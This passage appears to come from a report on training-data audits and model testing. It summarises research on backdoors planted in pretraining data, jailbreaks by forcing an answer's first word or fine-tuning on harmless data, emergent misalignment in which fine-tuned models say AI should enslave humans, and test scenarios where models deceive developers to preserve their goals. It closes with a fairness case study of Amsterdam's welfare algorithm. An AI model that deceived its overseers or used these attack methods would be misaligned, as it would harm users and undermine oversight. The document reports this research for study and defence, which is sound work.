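An auditor who samples training data at random has to read more documents as the data set grows, even though the attacker doesn't have to plant more. The 250 planted documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, or roughly one document in 620,000 if ordinary documents are about as long as the planted ones. An auditor who reads 10,000 documents would have a 1.6% chance of coming across a planted one, and would have to read nearly 1.9 million for a 95% chance. For the smallest model, about 86,000 would be enough for a 95% chance.

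Sampling is a good way to estimate a label error rate, but it is poorly suited to ruling out sabotage. If a sample of 10,000 documents contains no bad ones, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of all the documents are bad. In a dataset of about 155 million documents, that could still mean about 46,000 bad ones.

The attack has limits too. Souly and colleagues planted simple behaviours, and more complex ones might need more documents. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the one backdoor they tried this on. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the full post-training that commercial models get, and earlier results on this are inconclusive. An auditor can conclude from the study that defences have to work on every document or on the finished model.

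### The case for working on data

An audit is a search for faults in the data, but many people who work on data also believe that improving it is the best way to improve a model. The computer scientist Andrew Ng popularised the name "data-centric AI" for this approach in 2021. It was a reaction against teams that took the data set as given and spent their time adjusting the model. Its supporters wanted to hold the model fixed and improve the examples. Jung and colleagues count this shift among the reasons data quality has become a central concern for companies.

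Checking the training data is attractive because a doctor can spot a wrong label without knowing how to program, and correcting it benefits every model later trained on those data. The correction also does not depend on an operator remembering to switch something on.

A further argument for checking training data applies to open-weight language models, whose parameters some developers publish. Anyone can download such a model, run it without its safeguards and fine-tune it. The developer cannot recall the copies or control the systems that other people build around them, so any protection has to be built into the model. Developers usually use post-training to teach the model to refuse, but a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer are generally enough to undo that. O'Brien and colleagues, whose group included EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, investigated whether knowledge would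 be harder to bring out if the model had never acquired it.

### Taking dangerous knowledge out

Researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, a program first removed text about biology that might help someone make a weapon. It flagged every document containing two or more terms from a list. The strict version of the filter dropped all flagged documents, 8.42% of the main pretraining set. In the final stage of training, a milder version used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents and kept almost half of them. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training needed.

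The test questions covered knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. On subjects outside biology, they did as well as the unfiltered model. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, and the models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is more than ten times what the best post-training methods withstand. Those methods also failed after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, which did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

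This is strong evidence that work on data can do something that later work cannot, but the paper also reports limits. A filtered model can still answer correctly when its input includes a passage containing the answer, and a model with a search tool could find such passages itself. Adding a post-training method helped, but no combination tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. Three hundred million tokens of fine-tuning is also not much for a determined attacker. The researchers hope that a shortage of good material will limit attackers, since the data and test questions they borrowed had cost their makers over $200,000. Their models were small, had no training as chat assistants, and answered only multiple-choice questions.

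Filtering also complicates the idea of good data, because the filtered set is better only with respect to a hazard its makers had identified beforehand. In the final stage, the classifier passed nearly half of the text that the keyword list had flagged, so the strict filter removes a lot of ordinary science. The filtered set is therefore less complete than the original and less representative of what people write.

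### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Filtering seems to work for removing knowledge but much less well for preventing bad behaviour. In earlier studies, models trained without toxic and other harmful text were sometimes easier to prompt into misbehaving than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that precise facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without any precise knowledge.

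*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training text about AI affects how a model behaves. The internet is full of text about AI systems that deceive people or grab power, and a language model trained on it might learn that AI assistants act this way. The paper compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary text, and one on text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents about AI systems in difficult situations, which behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

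The test put each model in a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers to preserve its own goals. These are the shares of misaligned choices before post-training:

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
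| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than filtering, and doing both worked about as well as adding examples alone. The middle column would not be convincing by itself, because the researchers had generated thousands of documents about similar situations for each of those questions, which is close to training on the test questions. The right-hand column largely avoids this problem, because they wrote no documents for those 1,503 questions. However, the same language model wrote both sets of questions from texts about AI safety, so the two sets may resemble each other more than either resembles real use.

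Picking at random would give 50%, so the models with 45% and 51% may have been largely guessing. The harm from bad examples is therefore much less certain than the benefit from good ones, and it did not appear in the held-back questions.

The model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Both had the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. Developers can get most of this benefit without retraining a model from scratch. In a comparison of models after post-training, the rate was 13.2% with good examples throughout training and 15.2% with good examples only in a final 1% of training. Adding the good examples lowered average performance on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

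Tice and colleagues warn against reading their result as proof that training on good examples alone makes a system robustly safe. Their test asked models to choose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting with tools over a long task, something models of this size cannot do. They trained each model once, and their post-training was simpler than that of leading companies and lacked the reinforcement learning those companies now use. The good examples also did not prevent a known problem in which later training on narrowly unsafe data makes a model misbehave more broadly.

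### When to start

If adding and rewriting text helps, developers need to know when in pretraining to do it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Their measures included rewriting harmful passages to explain the danger, turning the worst ones into examples of refused requests, and tagging harmful text. They introduced the measures at the start of training for one model, after 20% of training for a second and after 60% for a third, using only safe text until then. They trained a fourth model on only safe text throughout.

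The best time to introduce the safety measures depended on how people would run the model. With the usual way of generating text, models were safest when the measures began after 20% or 60% of training. After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics, 20% was best. Some systems instead generate several continuations at once and discard those the model is likely to mark as harmful. For these, it was best to start the measures at the beginning of training, presumably because the model had longer to learn what the marker means. A data team therefore cannot settle the schedule without consulting the people who design the rest of the system.

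In this comparison, a model that starts on the safety material earlier also sees more of it, so timing and quantity change together. The paper acknowledges this flaw but reports that more material did not consistently give safer models. That is a reasonable answer, although the models are small and the study covers only four schedules.

Before post-training, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four when generating text in the usual way. An auditor who searched the four training sets for harmful passages would have rated that model's data the best.

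## Finding the failures that good data leave behind

A model can misbehave even when its training data have passed the audit. The data may leave a question open that training settles by chance, the model may combine harmless things it has learned into something harmful, or it may meet cases in use that differ from those in the data. These faults are hard to find by rereading the data. Testing the model works better, provided somebody thinks of the right test.

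### Same data, different models

A team might train a model to recognise school buses that are loading. In every recording, the bus has its red lights flashing and there are children on the pavement. A model can get every recording right by looking for either the lights or the children, so the recordings don't determine which it learns to look for. But only a model that looks for the lights will stop when the bus hides the children from view.

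Many models can fit the same training data equally well but have very different errors on cases from another distribution. This problem is called *underspecification*. Developers usually test a model on cases they held back from the same data set. Those cases come from the same distribution as the training data, so developers can't use them to tell such models apart.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a check for this. The developer trains the model several times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. If the resulting models score about equally on the held-back cases, the developer compares them on stress tests. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study on prostate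 cancer, lists the common kinds. A subgroup test uses one part of the data, such as buses filmed at dusk. A shifted test uses cases from another source, such as a different city. A contrastive test checks whether changing one thing in the input, such as whether children are visible, changes the output.

D'Amour and colleagues compared 50 separately trained copies of a standard image classifier. The copies performed almost identically on ordinary test images but differed more on distorted ones. Models that look for eye disease in photographs of the retina also performed about equally well on familiar types of camera but differed on a type missing from their training data. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* explains that behaviour can vary between training runs even after developers have dealt with known problems such as poorly curated data.

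*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) found a larger effect in speech recognition. The researchers fine-tuned a speech model six times on the same 460 hours of audiobook recordings, starting from identical parameters. The share of words the six models got wrong differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-back audiobook recordings, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection with a much wider range of speakers. A team that chose the model with the best audiobook score would have released the one that did worst on Common Voice.

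The seed also affected how well the models served different groups. In another test set, all six models did worst on Black speakers, but their error rates for this group differed by up to 4.68 points. The usual margin of error for a single model, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations of medical imaging studies to show that variation between seeds also raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model beats another.

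Ginjala and colleagues studied one family of models, in English, and estimated the spread from only six runs. Retraining shows a developer how much models with similar ordinary scores can differ, but it is expensive, and a hospital that buys a finished model can't do it. The hospital can still run stress tests on the model it plans to use to see how that model turned out.

### Shortcuts that every copy learns

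Looking for children instead of lights is *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but doesn't make it right. When underspecification is the cause, some copies of the model learn the shortcut and others don't, so they disagree on a stress test.

Now suppose sunlight washes out the red lights in many of the recordings, while the children are easy to see. The children are then the better clue in the data, and training that works as intended will favour them. All 50 copies will make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that they are safe. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish failures of underspecification from structural failures like this one, where a high score on the training data conflicts with the behaviour people want.

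A contrastive test can also catch structural failures. The tester removes the children from a picture of a loading bus and checks whether the model still recognises that the bus is loading. But the tester must first suspect that the model relies on the children, and the hazard list helps here too. A tester who starts from the hazard "the car moves past a loading bus" will ask what a loading bus can look like, and will eventually think of one with no child in sight.

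### Harmless statements, harmful answers

Language models can also combine information from their training text. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, tested whether a model can learn to give harmful answers from text that contains none. This is hard to test with real text, because people disagree about what is harmful and nobody knows everything a model was trained on. So the researchers built an artificial world called MedSafetyWorld, with 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 invented health effects. A program linked them at random, so that one drug, or two taken together, caused a given effect. It labelled some of the effects unsafe and turned the links into sentences.

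The sentences are of four kinds:

| | Safe effect | Unsafe effect |
|---|---|---|
| From drug to effect | Drug A lowers blood pressure | Drug B causes heart failure |
| From effect to drug | To lower blood pressure, drug A works | To cause heart failure, drug B works |

Only the last kind counts as harmful, because a poisoner could use it to choose a drug. The statement that drug B causes heart failure contains the same fact, but patients and doctors need it as a warning.

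The researchers trained a separate small model (135 million parameters) on each version of the data, then taught each one to answer questions and to refuse requests for ways to cause unsafe effects. All the models refused when asked directly, so the researchers tried two attacks. One forces the first word of the answer and lets the model continue, which often gets it past the point where it would have refused. The other fine-tunes the model on harmless examples before asking. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour, which here meant naming a correct drug.

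| Change to the training data | Forced first word | Harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All statements about unsafe effects removed | near zero | near zero |
| Harmful statements removed, safety reflections added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The first row matters most. That model's training data contained no sentence explaining how to cause heart failure. The data did include the fact that drug B causes it, and the statements about safe effects had trained the model to work back from an effect to a drug. The model probably combined the two. An auditor who read every sentence would have found nothing left to remove. Rewriting did even worse, probably because a warning that names the drug still links it to the effect.

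Removing every mention of an unsafe effect stopped both attacks, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Li and colleagues conclude that the model had too little data left to answer well. But the whole drop could come from the harmless questions about dangerous side effects, because this model had lost all the text that answers them. If the three kinds of harmless question count equally, a model that fails every question about side effects but is otherwise unchanged would score about 49%. The loss is still serious, because pharmacists have to know which drugs a patient must not take together.

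Safety Reflection Pretraining, the remedy in the last row, adds safety verdicts to the pretraining text. A program splits the text into short passages, and a classifier inserts "safe" or "unsafe" after each one, with the type of danger. The text ends after an "unsafe" verdict, so the model learns to stop there, and it learns to judge its own answers in the same way. The model's accuracy on harmless questions was 75.0%. The verdicts had to be in the pretraining text to have their full effect. One version of the forced-word attack succeeded 44.2% of the time when the researchers added the verdicts only in post-training, compared with 7.6% when the pretraining text included them.

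The researchers also tried the remedy on real text, with 1.7-billion-parameter models. When they forced the models to start with the first 20 characters of a harmful answer, the ordinary model continued with unsafe content in 64.2% of cases, compared with 7.5% for the model with reflections. The two models scored about the same on general ability.

The protection against fine-tuning depends on who controls the model. In the tests on real text, the provider mixed a few of its own training examples into the customer's data and prompted the model to begin each answer with a verdict. Omitting both measures raised the attack success rate from zero to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning, and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can omit them.

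It is uncertain how far results from the invented world apply to real models, because that world has one clear rule about what is harmful and a very regular structure, and its models are tiny. The paper also describes the harmless fine-tuning examples in two ways. In one, the model has to name the drug that causes a safe effect. If that is accurate, the examples are close to practice for the attack, and the 43.2% is less surprising. The forced-word result does not have this problem. Together, the two results show that a model can learn a harmful skill from harmless statements, but not how often this happens with ordinary web text.

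The result is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' success in filtering out biology. Their filter removed most text on the subject, including useful science, so it is closer to the third row than the first.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one task can also change its behavior on unrelated tasks. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer in the data contained a security flaw, with no comment to warn the user. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. After fine-tuning, the rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

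They call this *emergent misalignment*. It is the problem that the good examples of Tice and colleagues did not prevent.

A competent auditor would reject insecure code as training data, but the control experiments reveal a harder problem for audits. When the user in each example asked for insecure code, say for a lesson on security, fine-tuning on the same code did not make the model broadly misaligned. The effect therefore depends on more than the code, and Betley and colleagues suspect that it depends on the intent the model infers behind the answers.

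Number sequences can have a similar effect. In one experiment, a language model instructed to be evil continued lists of numbers, and the researchers deleted the instruction before using the output as training data. Models fine-tuned on the lists gave misaligned answers, especially to questions laid out like the training examples. These lists contained many numbers with bad associations, such as 666, so an auditor might have become suspicious. However, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that lists from a misaligned model could still make another model misaligned after researchers removed all such numbers. The filtered lists look innocent and only their source reveals the problem, which is a good reason to record which model generated any artificial data.

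Researchers disagree about the cause. Giordani (2025) argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that narrow fine-tuning gradually removes the good behaviour that earlier training put in place. But Betley and colleagues also found misaligned answers in a model fine-tuned straight after pretraining, with no post-training to undo, which is evidence against erosion being the whole explanation. This evidence is weaker than it could be because the model answered every question with code, making it difficult to distinguish malicious answers from more insecure code.

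To check whether fine-tuning has made a model misbehave more broadly, a tester asks it about subjects unrelated to the training data, both before and after fine-tuning. Some questions should use the format of the training data, since some models misbehaved only when they had to answer in code. Testing only refusals would miss most of the misbehavior, because the models fine-tuned on insecure code generally still refused harmful requests.

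### Harmless fine-tuning that weakens refusals

A model can also lose its refusals through ordinary fine-tuning, which companies often use to adapt a general model to their own work, such as answering customers' questions. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning on even common, harmless data sets can weaken a model's safeguards, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data does.

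Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how little it takes. They fine-tuned two open-weight models on everyday instructions and answers, then sent them harmful requests. They compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters, with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added ones. These are the attack success rates:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
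|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| 100 examples, full fine-tuning | 75.4% | 63.6% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| 5,000 examples, full fine-tuning | 71.2% | 57.9% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 9.1% |

The full fine-tuning did some general damage to Llama. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 69% to 55% after 100 examples, and to 28% after 5,000, which is close to guessing on a test with four options. A developer would notice such a drop. But general damage is a weaker explanation for Qwen, whose refusals collapsed after 100 examples even though its score fell only from 74% to 70%.

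LoRA does not guarantee safety, though it looks safe in the table when the data set is small. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning with LoRA on school mathematics problems substantially weakened refusals.

Guo and colleagues tried two methods of selecting a hundred fine-tuning examples whose effect on the parameters conflicted least with safety training. Attack success rates for the Llama models still exceeded 52% in every case. The choice of examples affected how much damage the fine-tuning did, but avoiding the worst examples did not prevent the damage.

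The damage was easy to repair. Ten examples of refused requests brought the rate down to zero in a model fine-tuned on 100 examples, and 50 were enough in a model fine-tuned on 5,000. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model still recognises harmful requests and that fine-tuning disturbs the last step, where recognition leads to refusal. In support, they found that copying internal values from the final layer of the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of its preference for refusing. They tested only mid-sized open models, so larger commercial ones may be harder to damage.

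A company that customises a model should therefore repeat the refusal tests after every round of fine-tuning, even if the data are harmless, because the supplier's results are for the model as it was before the company changed it.

### When the cases change

A model can also fail without any oddity in training, because the world it works in differs from its data. Let x stand for the input, such as a patient's readings, and y for the true outcome, such as whether the patient has sepsis. P(x, y) is how often each combination occurs in the training data, and P′(x, y) how often it occurs at run time. *Distribution shift* means that the two differ. There are three simple cases:

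- **Inputs:** P(x) changes but P(y|x), the chance of each outcome given the input, stays the same. For example, a sepsis alarm moves to a hospital with older patients, where the same readings in a patient of the same age still mean the same risk.
- **Base rates:** P(y) changes but P(x|y) stays the same. The *base rate* is the share of cases that truly have the property the model looks for. Sepsis may be rarer at the new hospital, although patients who have it look just as they did at the old one.
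- **The link between input and outcome:** P(y|x) changes. The hospital buys a laboratory machine that gives higher readings, so a number that used to signal danger is now normal.

Real shifts often combine these kinds of change. A perfect model would handle a change in inputs alone, because the right answer to each input stays the same. But actual models are reliable mainly on the kinds of input that were common in their training data. On other inputs, underspecification means their behaviour depends partly on chance, as with the unfamiliar retinal camera.

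Different kinds of shift need different checks. Comparing new inputs with old ones is enough to find a change in inputs. A change in the link between inputs and outcomes may leave the inputs unchanged, so the hospital has to find out what happened to recent patients. It also needs outcomes to measure a new base rate directly, and a model's overall accuracy can completely hide a change in the base rate.

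### The same test on a rarer condition

A hypothetical test detects 80% of the people who have a condition (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of those who don't (its specificity). Its developers try it on 500 people who have the condition and 500 who don't. It flags 400 of the first group and 100 of the second, so 80% of the people it flags have the condition.

A hospital then uses the test on a group in which only 5% of people have the condition. Of 1,000 people, 50 have it, and the test flags 40 of them. It also flags 20% of the other 950, which is 190 people. Only 40 of the 230 people it flags have the condition, or about 17%.

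In general, with sensitivity s, specificity c and base rate p, the share of correct alarms is

s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)).

The test is still right for 80% of people at either base rate, so a hospital that monitors only accuracy would see no change while its nurses made 190 needless calls. For 80% of the alarms to be right again without the test missing more patients, its specificity would have to rise from 80% to about 99%.

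A model trained on data deliberately balanced to include more cases of a rare condition will overestimate the risk in ordinary patients. A model trained on a welfare office's past investigations can make a similar error if wrongdoing is more common in those files than among all applicants.

If only the base rate has changed, the hospital can correct the risk estimates with simple arithmetic, without retraining the model, but it needs to know its own base rate, which is not in the training data. Suppose a model trained at a base rate of 50% gives a patient a risk of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. At a base rate of 5%, the odds before considering the patient's data are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1. Multiplying 4/1 by 1/19 gives odds of 4 to 19, a risk of about 17%.

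### Would better data have prevented it?

People who favour work on data can reply that the data were never good, and that better data would have solved the problem. A model that learned to look for children needed recordings of buses without children, and a model that fails on older patients needed data from older patients.

The reply is right about many of these failures, and some of the same studies support it. The safety reflections in *Beyond Safe Data* are a change to the training text, despite the paper's title, and ten examples of refusals are also data. In the speech study, Ginjala and colleagues repeated the training on 960 hours of more varied recordings. They compared the spread in results caused by the random seed with the spread caused by how strongly the model compresses sound, which is a design choice. The seed mattered more on 23 of 30 measures with 460 hours of recordings,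 but on only six with 960 hours.

Adding more of the same kind of data, from 100 to 460 hours of clean audiobook recordings, increased the spread between seeds by more than a third. Variety probably matters more than volume, although the experiment meant to separate the two was inconclusive. Training on 960 hours did not remove the effect, and the spread barely shrank on the measure of unequal service that the researchers had chosen in advance.

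The reply that "the data were not good enough" is meaningful only if an auditor could have known it before the model was trained. An auditor who has only the data set and a description of its use can see that audiobooks are poor preparation for the speakers in Common Voice, reject insecure code, or notice that half the patients in a data set have a condition that is rare on the ward. In these cases the reply is a real finding that someone could have made in time.

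The hundred everyday instructions and the MedSafetyWorld text without its harmful statements are different. The only reason to call these data bad is how the model behaved afterwards, so "good data" again only means data that produce good behaviour.

The six speech models are an even clearer case. All six were trained on the same recordings, so they score the same on every measure of data quality, and a buyer could not have found out which one to avoid by auditing the recordings.

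A defender can answer that audits improve. Now that researchers know how a model can work back from an effect to a drug, an auditor could look for text that supplies both the drug's effects and the skill of reasoning back from them. This is a good answer, and many data checks began this way. But the rule comes from testing a model, and someone still has to decide whether to follow it, because removing the facts also removes warnings about side effects. Other remedies change something besides the data. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* examines what happens when developers build clinicians' experience into a model, which can rule out some behaviours that patient records leave open.

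Some failures also come from things that happened after the data were collected. For example, older records can't show what the new laboratory machine's readings mean.

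## Measuring fairness before and after release

Stress tests show what mistakes a model makes, but not whom they harm. A model that performs well on average can still make most of its mistakes on one group of people, so whoever approves the system also has to compare its results across groups.

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to make an algorithm fair. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation. An algorithm used by the national government had contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the city wanted to show that it could do better. It tested Smart Check for bias, corrected the bias it found and then ran the model on live applications. It also gave journalists enough figures to follow what happened.

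### What Smart Check did

Normally a caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. An investigation can delay payments. The city hoped a model could do the first screening, so that there would be fewer investigations and a larger share of them would find a real problem.

Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It flagged every application with a score above 0.56. None of the features was a protected trait such as gender or nationality, and the city also tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's own entry in the Algorithm Register, after a flag one enforcement employee checked whether it was justified, another investigated, and someone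 in a different department made the decision.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the model learned from 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city also admitted that staff could interpret "investigation worthy" subjectively. If caseworkers had been quicker to apply the label to migrants, the model could learn to do the same without data on nationality, since other features may correlate with nationality.

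### Four measures of one model

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version of the model. "Wrongly flagged" means that the model flagged an application that did not warrant an investigation.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% |
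| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |

Among applicants with nothing wrong in their applications, the model was 70% more likely to flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. However, its flags on non-Dutch applicants were more often correct than its flags on Dutch applicants, so the model's critics and defenders could both cite true findings.

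The figures imply that the base rate of applicants worth investigating was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. Multiplying the share flagged by the false discovery rate gives the share of each group that was wrongly flagged: 53.04% × 33.33% = 17.68% for non-Dutch applicants and 34.58% × 39.60% = 13.7% for Dutch ones. Dividing this by the false positive rate gives the share not worth investigating: 17.68 / 43.88 = 40.3% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.70 / 25.86 = 53.0% for Dutch ones.

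That is enough to reconstruct what happened to 1,000 applicants from each group:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating, flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Worth investigating, missed | 243 | 261 |
| Not worth investigating, flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Not worth investigating, left alone | 226 | 393 |

These counts also give a fifth measure, the false negative rate. The model missed 41% of the non-Dutch applications that were worth investigating and 56% of the Dutch ones.

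### Why the measures can't all be equal

The same dispute had already arisen over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to be rated high risk. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool whose high-risk ratings are equally accurate for both cannot also have equal error rates for both. In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

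The proof only rearranges the earlier formula for the share of correct alarms, here called precision. Let p be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate (1 minus the specificity) and FNR its false negative rate (1 minus the sensitivity). Solving the formula for FPR gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, only p / (1 − p) can differ between them. If it does, their false positive rates must differ too, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly.

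If Amsterdam had built a model with a precision of two thirds and a false negative rate of 40% for both groups, its false positive rate would have been 44% for the group with a base rate of 60% and 27% for the group with a base rate of 47%. That gap is about as large as in the real model.

Two groups can score the same on some of the measures at once. Suppose a model flags 40% of each group and a third of the flags are wrong. The false positive share is then 13.3% for both. But the false positive rate is 33% for non-Dutch applicants and 25% for Dutch ones, and the model flags 45% of the non-Dutch applications that are worth investigating, compared with 57% of the Dutch ones. The mathematics rules out equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate model could narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in comparing the problem to whack-a-mole, in which reducing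 one kind of bias always increases another.

Someone therefore has to choose a measure, and that is a decision about values. Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions. The false positive share also has a practical advantage, because the city can calculate it without knowing the outcomes of people the model did not flag. But a burden spread evenly across groups can still fall unevenly on the blameless people in them. In the example above, a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application faces a higher risk of needless investigation than a Dutch one, even though the false positive shares are equal.

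This analysis assumes that the labels are correct, which can't be checked with any measure calculated from those same labels. If caseworkers had labelled too many non-Dutch applications as worth investigating, the true base rates would be closer together than 60% and 47%, and some flags counted as correct would be wrong.

### Correcting the training data

Before using the model on live applications, the city tested it on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

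Unusually, the city ran the same check on its caseworkers and found the opposite bias. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The team corrected the model by reweighting the training data, so that some examples counted more than others. Suppose 200 of 500 Western applicants and 300 of 500 non-Western applicants are labelled worth investigating. If nationality and label were unrelated, there would be 250 in each group. The usual method therefore gives each of the 200 a weight of 250/200, or 1.25, and each of the 300 a weight of 250/300, or 0.83. It reverses these weights for the applicants labelled not worth investigating, so that both groups look equally risky in the weighted data. Amsterdam's weights went in the same directions as in this example.

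If the labels differed because caseworkers had been unfair to migrants, the weights compensate for that distortion. If the labels reflected a real difference, the weights make the training data less accurate in order to spread the burden more evenly. The city could reasonably want either, but an auditor who scores the data on accuracy and representativeness would count the second as a defect.

As the team wanted, reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But reweighting also substantially widened the gap in the false discovery rate. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap widened too. The city had not checked for bias against parents, so it could not have noticed the change.

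Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, predicted this kind of problem, warning that a model corrected for migrants in general could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) found that models predicting deaths in intensive care had different error patterns across groups that combined characteristics, even some of the larger ones. Results for one characteristic at a time did not show these differences.

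Checking every combination of characteristics is only a partial solution, because the groups soon become too small. In the artificial patient data of *KAISEN* (2026), whether a gap was statistically significant depended on how large it was relative to the smallest detectable gap for that characteristic. A test that finds no bias in a small group may have included too few people to detect any.

The Participation Council, a committee of benefits recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the whole experiment. Its objection, which no bias test could have settled, was that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate.

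### The live pilot

According to Lighthouse Reports, the city ran the corrected model on incoming applications from June to August 2023, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The Algorithm Register lists the pilot as running from April to July. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications.

The bias came back in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Its performance had also fallen. It mostly led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

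In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council that he was stopping the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, had wanted perhaps another twelve months of testing, but he conceded that the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the project's final end to autumn 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

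Amsterdam then went back to its caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found that their decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, considers going back to them a decision too. He has a point, because refusing to release a model leaves the existing process in place, so the approver needs fairness figures for both the model and that process.

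### What could have reversed the bias

The *threshold* is the best explanation for the extra investigations. Over half the training cases were worth investigating, so the threshold of 0.56 that suited them was probably too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix by raising the threshold. The threshold is a weaker explanation for the reversal. Changing it can alter the gap between groups, but there is no obvious reason why that would have put Dutch applicants at a disadvantage.

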